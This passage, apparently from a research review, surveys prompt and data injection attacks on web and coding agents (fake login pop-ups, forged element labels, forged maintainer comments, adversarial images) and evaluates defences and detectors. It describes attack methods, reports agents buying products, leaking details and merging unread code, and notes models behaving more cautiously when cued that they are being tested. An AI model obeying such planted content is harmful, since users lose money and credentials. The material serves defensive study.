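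Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models compared a review's text with its star rating. When they paired a malicious negative review with a high rating, the attack success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% with Gemini. Comparing the two is little help as a defence, since the attacker chooses both the text and the rating.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much an agent's ordinary mistakes lower the attack's success rate. BrowserUse bought the attacker's product in 70.8% of runs when it started from the shop's home page, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. From the records of the runs, they attribute the difference to agents that went wrong before reaching the text. They therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the danger to a more reliable agent.

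### Login pages

The pop-up study suggests that an attacker who does not know the user's request will usually fail, but *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) provides a counterexample. Its attacker knows neither the request nor anything about the agent, yet succeeded in 86% of attempts on average. The attack uses a login prompt, which fits almost any request. Many sites ask visitors to log in before they can continue, so an agent can mistake the prompt for a normal step whether it is looking for a flight or a film.

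Guo and colleagues copied 80 pages from real sites and added a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary, with a button that led to a fake login page. They used a language model to fit the wording to each page and to screen it before the test, which makes this a stronger attack than one generic pop-up used on every page. They gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks and invented personal details, and counted an attack as successful only when an agent typed some of those details into the fake form.

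On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of tasks and entered details in 86%. The models were the older GPT-4o and the newer Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini and Claude went on from the click to the form most consistently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues had warned of this pattern, in which being good at finishing tasks makes the outcome worse once a model has accepted the attacker's premise.

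The attack worked on three agents that choose and check their actions in different ways. When Guo and colleagues ran GPT-4o in each of them, the attack success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. Repeating the attack made it succeed more often. In BrowserUse, each of the four models leaked details on all 80 pages within nine attempts.

This attacker controls the whole page and the login form behind it, so the result doesn't measure what an attacker who can only post a review or comment could do. The 86% rate also applies only to agents that have already reached a copied page.

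### Optimised text and images

All these attacks use sentences that a person could write and understand. Researchers can also search automatically for text or small changes to an image that make a particular model choose a particular action. The resulting text may look like nonsense, and the image may look ordinary.

Johnson, Pham and Le reported in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (July 2025) that such text made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, take the attacker's chosen action for at least 83% of 200 test instructions on each of five sites. It also made the model leak a username or password on 6 of 11 login pages for which the text had not been optimised. On three of the five sites, the chosen action was a click on a link or an advertisement. In at least two of these cases, the target was a fixed element label, so the attack would miss its target if the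 agent's software numbered the page differently. The text had no effect on two other models. Like the pop-ups, it tended to fail when the user's instruction left only one obvious thing to do.

An image attack from October 2026 does not need the target item to have a fixed label. The attacker cannot predict the label, because the item's position and the items around it change between visits. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) changed a single picture on the page, such as a product photo, and agents clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average. They prepared the picture for many possible arrangements of items, and the success rate dropped by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points in arrangements they had not used. The success rate of an earlier image attack that always aimed at the same label never exceeded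 12.5% in that test.

The main limit on this result is that Han and colleagues tested only older models that anyone can download. The attacker also needs full access to the model while preparing the picture. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same access and confines the attacker to an advertising slot or product image on an otherwise legitimate site.

Han and colleagues also tried an adapted version of the text attack from *EIA*, which succeeded in only 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. The original attack reached 70%, but it was tested on a different model and aimed to make the agent fill in a form, while the adapted version aimed to make it click a product. An attack's success rate in the paper that introduced it can be a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere.

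Some image attacks need no access to the model. Wang and colleagues took the pack of cola that agents chose least often out of three and added false promotional claims to its picture. Agents then chose it 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for that pack, they chose it 23.33% of the time. The test was small and used a single set of products.

### What simulated sites can and cannot show

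On a copied site, researchers can let an agent delete a project or hand over a password, which would be illegal or cruel on a real one. They can then check the site's final state and repeat the run with one detail changed. Comparisons such as the exact label against "here", or the home page against the planted text, would be very hard to make on live websites.

The rates apply less well outside the tests. None of these studies measures how often an agent encounters planted text in ordinary use, or how quickly a site's moderators would remove it. Guo and colleagues hosted their fake pages on their own machines, so a browser's warnings about known phishing sites would not have appeared. The tests also mostly used bare models or openly available agents. A company selling a browser agent may add filters and confirmation steps, which could lower the rates.

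Another weakness of simulated sites is that a model may notice it is being tested. Li, Chew and colleagues examined 4,608 runs by six frontier models on four published tests of prompt injection in *WARP*. When asked what a run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every test as evaluations.

To test whether this affects behaviour, Li and colleagues used *DoomArena*, a framework by Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) that inserts attacks into existing agent benchmarks. Adding a cue that the run was an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an equally long cue about something else did not. Models are therefore more careful when told they are being tested. The experiment does not measure how much of their normal caution on these benchmarks comes from having already guessed that they are being tested.

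Newer models resist most fixed attacks. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of 27.0% on WASP and 22.3% on DoomArena across the six models, and the contest attacks that Kurakin and colleagues replayed against recent Gemini and Claude models succeeded far less often. But on 50 new tasks that Li and colleagues designed to be more realistic, attacks succeeded against the same six models in 80.7% of runs. Those attacks were also adaptive, so realism alone cannot account for the increase.

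## Experiments with forged element labels

Data injection can still work on a model that ignores every order planted in a web page, as in the example of the fake "load more reviews" button. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues published experiments that carry out this attack with a product review. The review imitates an entry in the page outline, using a real button's element label, and contains no order.

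The researchers put such a review on a test shop page that had a one-click purchase button, then asked an agent to summarise each customer review. The model mistook the forged text for a button that would show more of the review, which is reasonable to click when summarising reviews. When it tried to click this fake button, the software pressed the purchase button instead.

Choi and colleagues compare the attack to cross-site scripting, because any site that displays text from its visitors could carry it. The two attacks spread in similar ways, but a forged label lets the attacker do less. A malicious script can do many things in a victim's browser, whereas a forged label can only lead the agent to press something already on the page, and only if the agent decides to click the fake. That is still enough to do harm on many sites. They suggest that in a cloud storage service, a forged file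 identifier could make an agent act on one of the victim's own files.

### Three products that failed and one that resisted

The attack worked on Anthropic's browser extension Claude in Chrome, the open-source extension Nanobrowser, and Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse. All three numbered the elements in sequence, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number.

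An attacker can predict that number only if the page above the button stays the same, because an extra banner or menu item would shift it. The researchers controlled the layout of their test page, so their demonstration does not show how often an attacker would have the right number on a large shop that adapts its pages to each visitor.

The attacker also has to know what an outline entry looks like. Choi and colleagues read Nanobrowser's public source code and reverse-engineered the other products. Companies can't rely on keeping this format secret, because the software that produces it runs on the user's computer.

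Antigravity's outline gave each element's screen position next to its number, and forged positions worked too. Random labels alone would therefore not protect an agent that also accepts coordinates from the outline.

The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which uses random labels, even though Choi and colleagues had also worked out its outline format. This result alone is weak evidence that random labels prevent the attack, which could have failed for another reason. But in a separate test with numbered labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted every exact forgery, which suggests that the random labels, rather than a more careful model, protected Atlas.

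### What the user approves

Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but the dialogue showed only that Claude wanted to click something on the website. It didn't include the button's name or the reason for the click, so users could not have distinguished the purchase from a harmless click.

More detail in the dialogue would help only if it came from a reliable source. The model misidentifies the button as one that opens a review, so any description it writes will be wrong. The software's table points to the real button, so a dialogue that took the name from there would have shown the user that the click was a purchase.

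Choi and colleagues saw the problem with model-written descriptions when they attacked coding agents. They posted a GitHub comment with a forged author line, so that a stranger's suggested fix seemed to come from one of the project's maintainers. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, Claude Code requested permission to run the attacker's command and described it as the maintainer's suggestion, so the permission dialogue made the attack look more trustworthy. The same forgery worked on OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another test, a forged record of earlier steps led all three agents to treat a code change as already inspected and harmless, and they merged it without reading it.

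FPT IS, a security company, describes approval in Anthropic's extension differently in its article on the research, *Agent Data Injection*. It says the user approves a plan at the start, before the model has read the page, and the agent then acts without asking again. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings. In both, the user approves the agent's actions without learning that they include a purchase.

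The article also describes what happened after the click in a test with Claude Opus 4.8. The order had already gone through when the model noticed the planted review, correctly identified the attack and refused to press "OK" on the message about the order. The model could evidently recognise the forgery, but only after seeing the result of its click.

### Have the companies fixed it?

The researchers told the companies about the attacks in January 2026, according to FPT IS. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out. Choi reported in a July post, *Agent Data Injection*, that the attack on Anthropic's extension still worked with the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. According to FPT IS, Choi told The Hacker News the same month that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

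In mid-November the post was still on the website of CompSec Lab, Choi's research group at Seoul National University, unchanged and with no mention of a fix. This is weak evidence that the attack still works, because the group may not have repeated the test since July and a company could have changed its product without announcing it. FPT IS knows of no use of the attack outside demonstrations.

### Tests on six models

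A demonstration on a product shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure this, Choi and colleagues tested six models from the second half of 2025 without any agent software around them. They wrote 45 test cases in Nanobrowser's outline format and asked the models questions such as which label belonged to the "Submit" button. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data. The first three columns of figures below are attack success rates, and the last two are utility, meaning here correct answers when there was no attack.

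| Model | Numbered labels | Random labels, attacker has the right one | Numbered labels, characters stripped | Utility, no defence | Utility, characters stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 8.3% | 97.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 100.0% | 77.8% |
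| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 100.0% | 18.3% | 97.8% | 80.6% |

Attacks with forged labels succeeded against every model at least a third of the time. Anthropic's and Google's larger models did better than their smaller ones, but the differences are uncertain. All the rates for numbered labels are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model may have faced only 15 attacks. If so, an observed rate of 5 in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

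The rates also do not measure how often a working agent would press the wrong button, because the question required these models to name a label. An agent that already has all the reviews it needs may not click anything.

Attackers could easily imitate an outline entry exactly, because the web agents did nothing to neutralise page text that looked like one. FPT IS argues that the model therefore "misunderstands nothing" and reads a structure that someone forged earlier. That is roughly right for an exact copy, which might also fool a strict parser, but it does not explain the results with inexact copies. Choi and colleagues tested four imitations on GPT-5.2 with the wrong punctuation, which a parser would have rejected, and they still succeeded 20.0% to 53.3% of the time.

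A parallel test used 112 cases in JSON, a format in which programs exchange records such as emails and calendar entries. Software that writes JSON escapes the characters that separate one part of a record from the next, so the attacker could not copy a real record exactly. Attacks still succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, and the attacker's choice of punctuation made little difference with GPT-5.2. Whether the forged record was complete mattered more. Incomplete records succeeded in at most 20.0% of attempts on any of the six models.

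Escaping page text in the same way would probably help web agents somewhat. It would remove the exact copies, which fooled GPT-5.2 every time, but inexact copies would remain.

### Random labels and character stripping

Random labels reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all six models when the attacker kept the old number or guessed wrongly, and utility did not change. This result follows almost directly from the design, because even if a model chooses the forged entry, the software has no button under that label, so the worst result should be a failed click.

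An attacker is very unlikely to guess a label, because there are about 2.2 billion possible labels of six characters. Putting many guesses on one page doesn't improve the odds of any one click, because the agent clicks only one entry at a time. With 1,000 forged buttons, the chance that one of them has the right label is 1,000 times higher, but the chance that the agent picks that one is 1,000 times lower. Each click on a forged button still has about one chance in 2.2 billion of reaching the purchase button, so the attacker would need about 22 million such clicks for a 1% chance of success. The example label that Choi and colleagues give from Atlas has eight characters, which appear to be hexadecimal digits. That would make 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible labels.

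When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the right random label, the success rate rose to between 60% and 100%. For four of the models, this was higher than the rate with ordinary numbers, possibly because a repeated number looks out of place in a sequence, while random labels have no order to disrupt. The samples were small, but the results suggest that random labels alone do not make models less likely to follow a forged label.

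In the JSON test, by contrast, adding random characters to the field names kept the attack success rate at or below 3.0%, even when the attacker had the correct characters. But Choi and colleagues had also told the models to trust only fields with those characters, and they describe no such instruction for the web test. The instruction may explain some of the difference.

Character stripping tries to remove the forgery before the model reads it. Choi and colleagues deleted quotation marks, brackets and other characters that had worked in the earlier attacks. The attack then failed every time on three models, but still succeeded 8.3% of the time on GPT-5.2, 18.3% on Gemini 3 Flash and 26.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had chosen the characters from tests on GPT-5.2 alone, which may partly explain why Gemini and Claude did worse. They also did not let the attacker search for characters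 the filter had missed, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Stripping also reduced utility by 17 to 31 percentage points, from between 97.8% and 100% to between 67.2% and 80.6%, because the filter damaged ordinary content such as web addresses and file paths. The loss might be smaller for an agent that only summarises product reviews, and larger for one that has to follow links or find files.

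Random labels are the better remedy for forged element labels, since they did not reduce utility in this test and gave complete protection as long as the labels stayed secret. But they protect only data that has a label or field name to randomise, so they do not stop forged sentences in a page's running text.

### A whole agent with defences

Choi and colleagues also tested data injection against complete agents on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates Slack, email, cloud storage, banking and travel planning. Its tasks don't use web pages, so the results apply to web agents only by analogy. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on 96 ordinary tasks and wrote 108 data injections. A typical injection was an email containing text that looked like a second email from a different sender. For comparison, they ran the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections.

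Without added defences, instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and data injection in 49.1%. OpenAI's training had made GPT-5.2 very good at ignoring the benchmark's injected instructions, but this resistance did not extend to forged data.

Some of that gap may come from the choice of attacks. The instruction injections had been public since 2024, which gave developers time to train models against them, while the data injections were new. If models mostly recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, new instruction injections might have done better than 0.2%. Some data injections also had an easier goal. They only had to make the agent's final answer wrong, for example by getting it to include a fake payment in a total, rather than make the agent take a harmful action.

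The researchers then added defences one at a time. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a trained detector. Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a model to judge whether an action fits the user's request. IsolateGPT, Progent and CaMeL are research systems that restrict what an agent can do. CaMeL's full versions use information-flow control.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
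| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| Random characters in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, without information-flow control | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 data injections and only 326 of the 935 instruction injections (34.9%), so the low success rate of the instruction injections was mostly due to the model. FPT IS reports that the same defences blocked nearly all the older attacks but let half of the new ones through. This comparison gives the defences too much credit, because the agent resisted 99.8% of the older attacks without any of them.

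AlignmentCheck approved 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases. In the other 13 it gave an unrelated reason, which could have led the human to make the wrong decision. This kind of check has little evidence of an attack to work with, because an agent that acts on forged data is usually still doing what the user asked.

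IsolateGPT has the agent plan its actions before it reads outside data, but a forged value can pass through such a plan without changing any of its steps. Choi and colleagues suspect that the small improvement came instead from the part of the system that carries out the plan, which attended more closely to the expected format because its task was narrower.

Progent applies rules to the agent's actions, and it blocked attacks where a rule covered the forged value. CaMeL without information-flow control did about as well. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions and has a second model extract values from that text, but forged data often made the second model extract the wrong values.

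The 23.1% for CaMeL's normal version is not a fair measure of information-flow control, because the software lost track of where data had come from when the second model extracted it. Choi and colleagues, who found the problem, concluded that it was a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The strict version, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack.

Strict CaMeL stopped all 53 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%), compared with 83 (86.5%) for the undefended agent. Random characters in field names stopped 22 of the 53 attacks, and the agent still completed 80 tasks (83.3%). With Progent, the agent completed 81.4% of tasks, but someone has to write and maintain rules for each kind of action.

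The attacks that got past the random characters mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a history of payments. The agent included the item even though its field names had the wrong characters. A click needs one particular label, so random labels should protect a web agent's buttons better than they protected these lists. Information-flow control may do worse on the web than it did in this test. Choi and colleagues expect that tracking data closely enough to stop these attacks will often reduce utility, especially with large, loosely structured material such as web pages.

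## Experiments with filters on fixed attacks

Many filters inspect text before the agent's model receives it. One of them, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged about a third of the older instruction injections and none of the forged data. The simplest filters compare the text with a list of patterns. Others are trained models that classify a whole page or screenshot, and the most elaborate first pick out the parts of a page likely to contain an injection. Researchers mostly test filters on fixed attacks, which shows how well the filters handle existing attacks.

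### Pattern lists

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a typical pattern filter for chatbots that look things up in documents. The filter looks for orders to ignore earlier instructions, attempts to give the model a new role, and requests for the system prompt. Some of its patterns are regular expressions, which match every string of a certain form, and others match particular words that appear close together. Depending on how certain the match is, the filter passes the text on with a warning, replaces the matching part with a placeholder, or blocks the text. For a web agent, a false alarm would do less damage with a placeholder than with a block, because the agent would lose one passage instead of the whole page.

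The software normalises the text before looking for matches. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes a more thorough version in CASCADE, its filter for text that passes between a model and its tools. CASCADE decodes seven common encodings, replaces look-alike letters and applies 93 regular expressions to four versions of each text. On its own, this pattern-matching stage flagged 6.05% of harmless texts.

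An attacker can also hide text on a web page from human visitors, for example by placing it off screen or in an image's description. According to *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve web text, removing hidden text and normalising characters made models follow planted instructions less often, though this filtering may also remove useful content. Neither step affects instructions written in plain, visible words.

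*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, May 2026) tested how far a pattern filter depends on the exact form of an attack. The agent in this study analyses compiled programs rather than web pages. A tool converts a program whose source code is missing back into readable code, and the model reports what the program does. The attacker stores text in the program that imitates the markers a chat system puts between turns, followed by the code of a different program. The model mistakes this for the tool's output and describes the wrong program, much as a web agent mistakes a forged label for a real one.

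The imitated markers use angle brackets, so the filter flagged any text between a pair of them. Crawford and McClure then changed the angle brackets to square brackets in 20 attacks, and the filter flagged none of them. The change weakened the attacks, but 8 still worked on the model Qwen3-8B, down from 20, and 10 still worked on the larger gpt-oss-120b, down from 13. The defender could add square brackets to the pattern, but ordinary code uses them constantly, so the filter would then flag many harmless programs.

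A trained classifier handled the change better. It flagged all 20 attacks in both versions when given a list of the text stored in each program. It did worse on the reconstructed code, which is what the agent reads, flagging 15 of 24 functions with the original brackets and 17 of 24 with the new ones.

### Checking what goes out

A filter can also check what a model sends out. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three invented secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, revising its messages after each round of replies. One defence was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks against this check, used alone or with other defences. (They describe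 six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

An input filter in the same study, which combined patterns with a language model as a second screen, failed after 39 rounds of ten attacks. The filter had to handle requests that could take any form, while the output check only had to recognise the text of the system prompt, which stayed the same however the attacker worded the request.

The score of zero is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the researchers counted leaks in almost the same way as the filter blocked them. A reply counted as a leak if it contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt, and the filter blocked all of these. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and the researchers would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues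 acknowledge this gap. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

For a web agent, the software would also need rules for where each secret is allowed, because a user ordering a kettle wants the agent to enter a card number on the shop's payment page. The check would not stop an unwanted click on a purchase button, which sends no secret text.

### Detectors and what they respond to

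WAInjectBench, which Liu and colleagues first published in October 2025, compares twelve ways of detecting injections in text or images. PromptArmor asks a language model whether a text contains malicious instructions. Known-answer detection tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel is a version of this method that uses a model trained against a simulated attacker. Other detectors convert the text or image into a vector and classify that, or use a language model trained to classify the input directly.

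The table shows the share of attacks that the best single text detector caught and the share that GPT-4o caught from screenshots.

| Attack | Best text detector | GPT-4o on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Fake form fields with an explicit order | 100% | 77.6% |
| Fake form fields without one | 0% | not tested |
| Pop-ups | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| Forum posts and issues from WASP | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Pixel changes that people cannot notice | not tested | 0% |

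The text detectors caught many attacks that contained an explicit order and hardly any that did not. They also rarely caught the pop-ups, although these did contain orders. Liu and colleagues think the other text in the pop-ups obscured the orders. The pop-ups were much easier to detect in screenshots because they changed the look of the page.

These results are mostly out of date, since the strongest detectors ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a 2026 test on many of the same attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught more than 99% of the pop-ups and every WASP attack. Fitting a detector to one known attack was also a poor solution, since a classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on half of the WASP texts caught 90% of the rest but none of the other attacks.

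Combining detectors helped only slightly. When a flag from any one of the five text detectors counted as a detection, they caught 30.8% of attacks on average, compared with 27.7% for the best one alone, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1.7%. The combined false-positive rate for forum comments was 2.48%. Pages in that part of the test averaged 6.7 comments, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the combined detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages if errors on different comments were independent.

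### A fast check of screenshots

SnapGuard, by Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, tries to find injections in screenshots without a large model. Its first test rests on the observation that injected content often makes an image smoother. At each pixel, the software measures the gradient g, or how sharply the brightness changes there, and then computes the variance over the whole image:

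φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

A page full of text and pictures has a high φ. SnapGuard treats an image as suspicious if φ is below 4,450, a threshold chosen so that at most 5% of harmless images fall below it. The second test reads the text in the image twice, once as it is and once with the near-white areas inverted to reveal faint lettering. It then searches for patterns such as requests to click, invitations to follow a link and demands for passwords, which many legitimate pages also contain.

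SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average and flagged 4% of harmless embedded images and 14% of harmless screenshots. GPT-4o caught 55%, with almost no false alarms, but took eight times as long. Du and colleagues rank SnapGuard higher because its F1 score was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks caught, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

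F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common attacks are. This test had 2,185 malicious images and only 948 harmless ones, so false alarms had little effect on precision. Most pages on the real web are presumably harmless, so a detector that flags one screenshot in seven would interrupt the agent often, and GPT-4o might be the better choice despite its lower recall.

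### A detector for whole pages

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that runs alongside the agent and receives the HTML, the screenshot and the user's request. The researchers trained it on about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms. Roughly half the examples were harmless, and many of these contained an added banner, pop-up or message without an attack, so the detector could not do well by flagging every pop-up.

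Because WARD is itself a language model, an attacker can also plant text meant to convince it that a page is safe. Cao and colleagues trained it on such text, which raised the smaller version's detection rate from 39% to 100% on pop-up attacks that carried a misleading verdict in both the HTML and the screenshot. The test used different misleading text from the training, but the researchers wrote both.

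Both versions of WARD also caught every attack in four older public sets, including the pop-ups and WASP. On copied sites from the WebArena benchmark, the smaller version flagged 0.26% of 7,605 harmless steps and reduced the agent's task completion by 0.37 percentage points. An earlier detector of the same type flagged 13.12% and reduced task completion by 7.88 points. WARD's low false-alarm rate was measured on only six types of site, and the open web is far more varied.

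### Injections from live websites

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in these tests themselves, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes most of its injections from live websites. Of its 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 use injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 use injections from an earlier test set, BrowseSafe. Several of the *BrowseSafe++* researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser and so has a commercial interest in the results.

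Each pair is a page with an injection and the same page without it. Chen and colleagues kept the wording of each injection but had a language model rewrite the page around it to remove personal information. The pairing prevents a detector from scoring well by learning, for example, that forum pages are more often malicious than news pages.

They trained a small text detector of 0.8 billion parameters on 29,500 of the pairs. For a page x, the detector gives a score f(x), and training reduces

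½ × (error on attacked page + error on clean page) + 0.75 × softplus(0.5 − f(attacked) + f(clean))

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero when the attacked page scores far higher than its clean twin, and grows as that margin shrinks. The detector therefore learns both to classify single pages and to rank each attacked page above its twin. To score a page, it splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest window score, so an injection counts equally wherever it is on the page. Longer pages have more windows, and so probably more chances of a false alarm.

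The test compared this detector with general models that received a written policy and had to classify pages as containing an injection or not. FPR is the false-positive rate.

| Model | F1, HTML | FPR, HTML | F1, tree | FPR, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 98.29 | 1.35% | 92.98 | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.55 | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 89.67 | 19.13% |
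| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.44 | 4.84% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the general models, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on whether it read them as HTML, an accessibility tree or Markdown (a simplified text format). Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The small detector also cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

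The comparison favours the small detector, because its training pages came from the same process as the test pages. The detector also did much better on HTML than on the tree, although both contained the same injections. The researchers' way of inserting injections may have left traces in the HTML that a detector could learn. Pairing the pages does not remove such traces, because only one page of each pair has them.

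CASCADE's developers found a severe case of this problem when they audited their own test set. Almost two thirds of the records were texts placed in one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether the text was an attack. Adding the templates to the same texts raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it

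Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the general models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74%), the same model had flagged the same page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.59%.

A model that can recognise an injection may therefore still obey one if nothing prompts it to look for injections during its task. These figures include partial obedience, such as adding a sentence the attacker wanted to an otherwise correct answer. Far fewer attacks would have reached the attacker's full goal. The prompt had also told the models to finish the task without asking for confirmation.

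The result also supports screening pages separately, even with the agent's own model. Blocking every page that the model flagged would have stopped about three quarters of the injections that the models followed. With Claude Sonnet 5, it would also have blocked 21% to 28% of harmless pages.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test carried an injection. Suppose instead that the true share is one page in 1,000, which is an assumption and not a measurement. A million pages would then include 1,000 attacked pages and 999,000 harmless ones. The published accuracy on HTML, 98.30%, implies that the small detector catches about 98% of attacks, because in a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean pages

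recall = 2 × accuracy − (1 − false-positive rate) = 2 × 0.983 − 0.9865 ≈ 0.98

The same kind of calculation gives the other rows of the table. For the stricter setting, Chen and colleagues chose a second threshold to reduce false alarms.

| Detector, reading HTML | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small detector | about 980 | about 13,500 |
| Small detector, stricter setting | about 972 | about 8,300 |
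| GPT-6 Astra | about 965 | about 143,000 |

At the normal setting, about 14 of every 15 alarms would be false. The stricter setting would miss eight more attacks but avoid about 5,200 false alarms, which seems better if each alarm interrupts a user. If errors were independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages during a task would have about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm with the small detector at its normal setting, and a 95% chance with GPT-6 Astra.

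The way Chen and colleagues collected their pages suggests that this is a practical problem. The deployed agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote on whether each page contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by this standard. The agent's developers may have wanted a classifier that flags generously, and the vote may have rejected some real attacks, but a product that stopped at every flag would usually have stopped unnecessarily.

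### Finding the suspicious part

Software that can locate an injection can remove it and let the agent use the rest of the page. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) locates injections in two steps. The first extracts parts of the page that an attacker might have written, such as comments, emails, forms and pop-ups. Code patterns find most of these, but pop-ups vary too much, so a language model looks for them. In one test, patterns alone found only 1% of the pop-ups, while the model found all of them.

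In the second step, another language model compares each part with the rest of the page. It checks, for example, whether a form asks for information that another form already collects, or whether a pop-up is unrelated to the page's purpose. This can expose an attack that contains no instructions, such as a duplicate form field.

With both detectors running on GPT-4o, WebSentinel classified 99.1% of pages correctly, compared with 87.1% for PromptArmor, the best existing detector in the test. When WebSentinel's model received the extracted parts without the surrounding page, it missed 49.7% of the fake form fields, up from 1.2%, and its false-positive rate on ordinary pages from the same source rose from 1.3% to 54.8%.

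WebSentinel's extraction rules fit the test closely. They cover eight kinds of page element, each corresponding to one of the five attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. For comments, the rules match the particular code that Reddit and GitLab use, so another forum could need new rules. Another rule matches code that alters pixels. In the test, every page with the pixel attack contained such code and no clean page did, so this rule alone could have separated the two groups perfectly. Real websites also use such code for harmless purposes, such as editing photos, and the test did not measure how often WebSentinel would flag those sites.

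### One detector, several scores

Several of these studies tested the same older detectors on attacks from the same original papers. Their results differ so much that a detection rate from a single study is weak evidence of how well a detector works in general. The table gives the share of attacks caught. VPI is a set of planted pop-ups, emails and messages.

| Detector and attack | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
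|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, pop-ups | 0.9% | 34.7% | 87.9% |
| PromptArmor, WASP | 60.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| PromptArmor, VPI | 86.9% | 79.9% | 7.5% |
| BrowseSafe, fake form fields | not tested | 25.7% | 94.8% |

Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues gave the detector separate passages of text, while Wang and colleagues gave it whole pages. The 87.9% is also misleading, because PromptArmor did no better than chance in that test. Its accuracy was 49.8% on equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, so it must have flagged about 88% of the harmless pages too.

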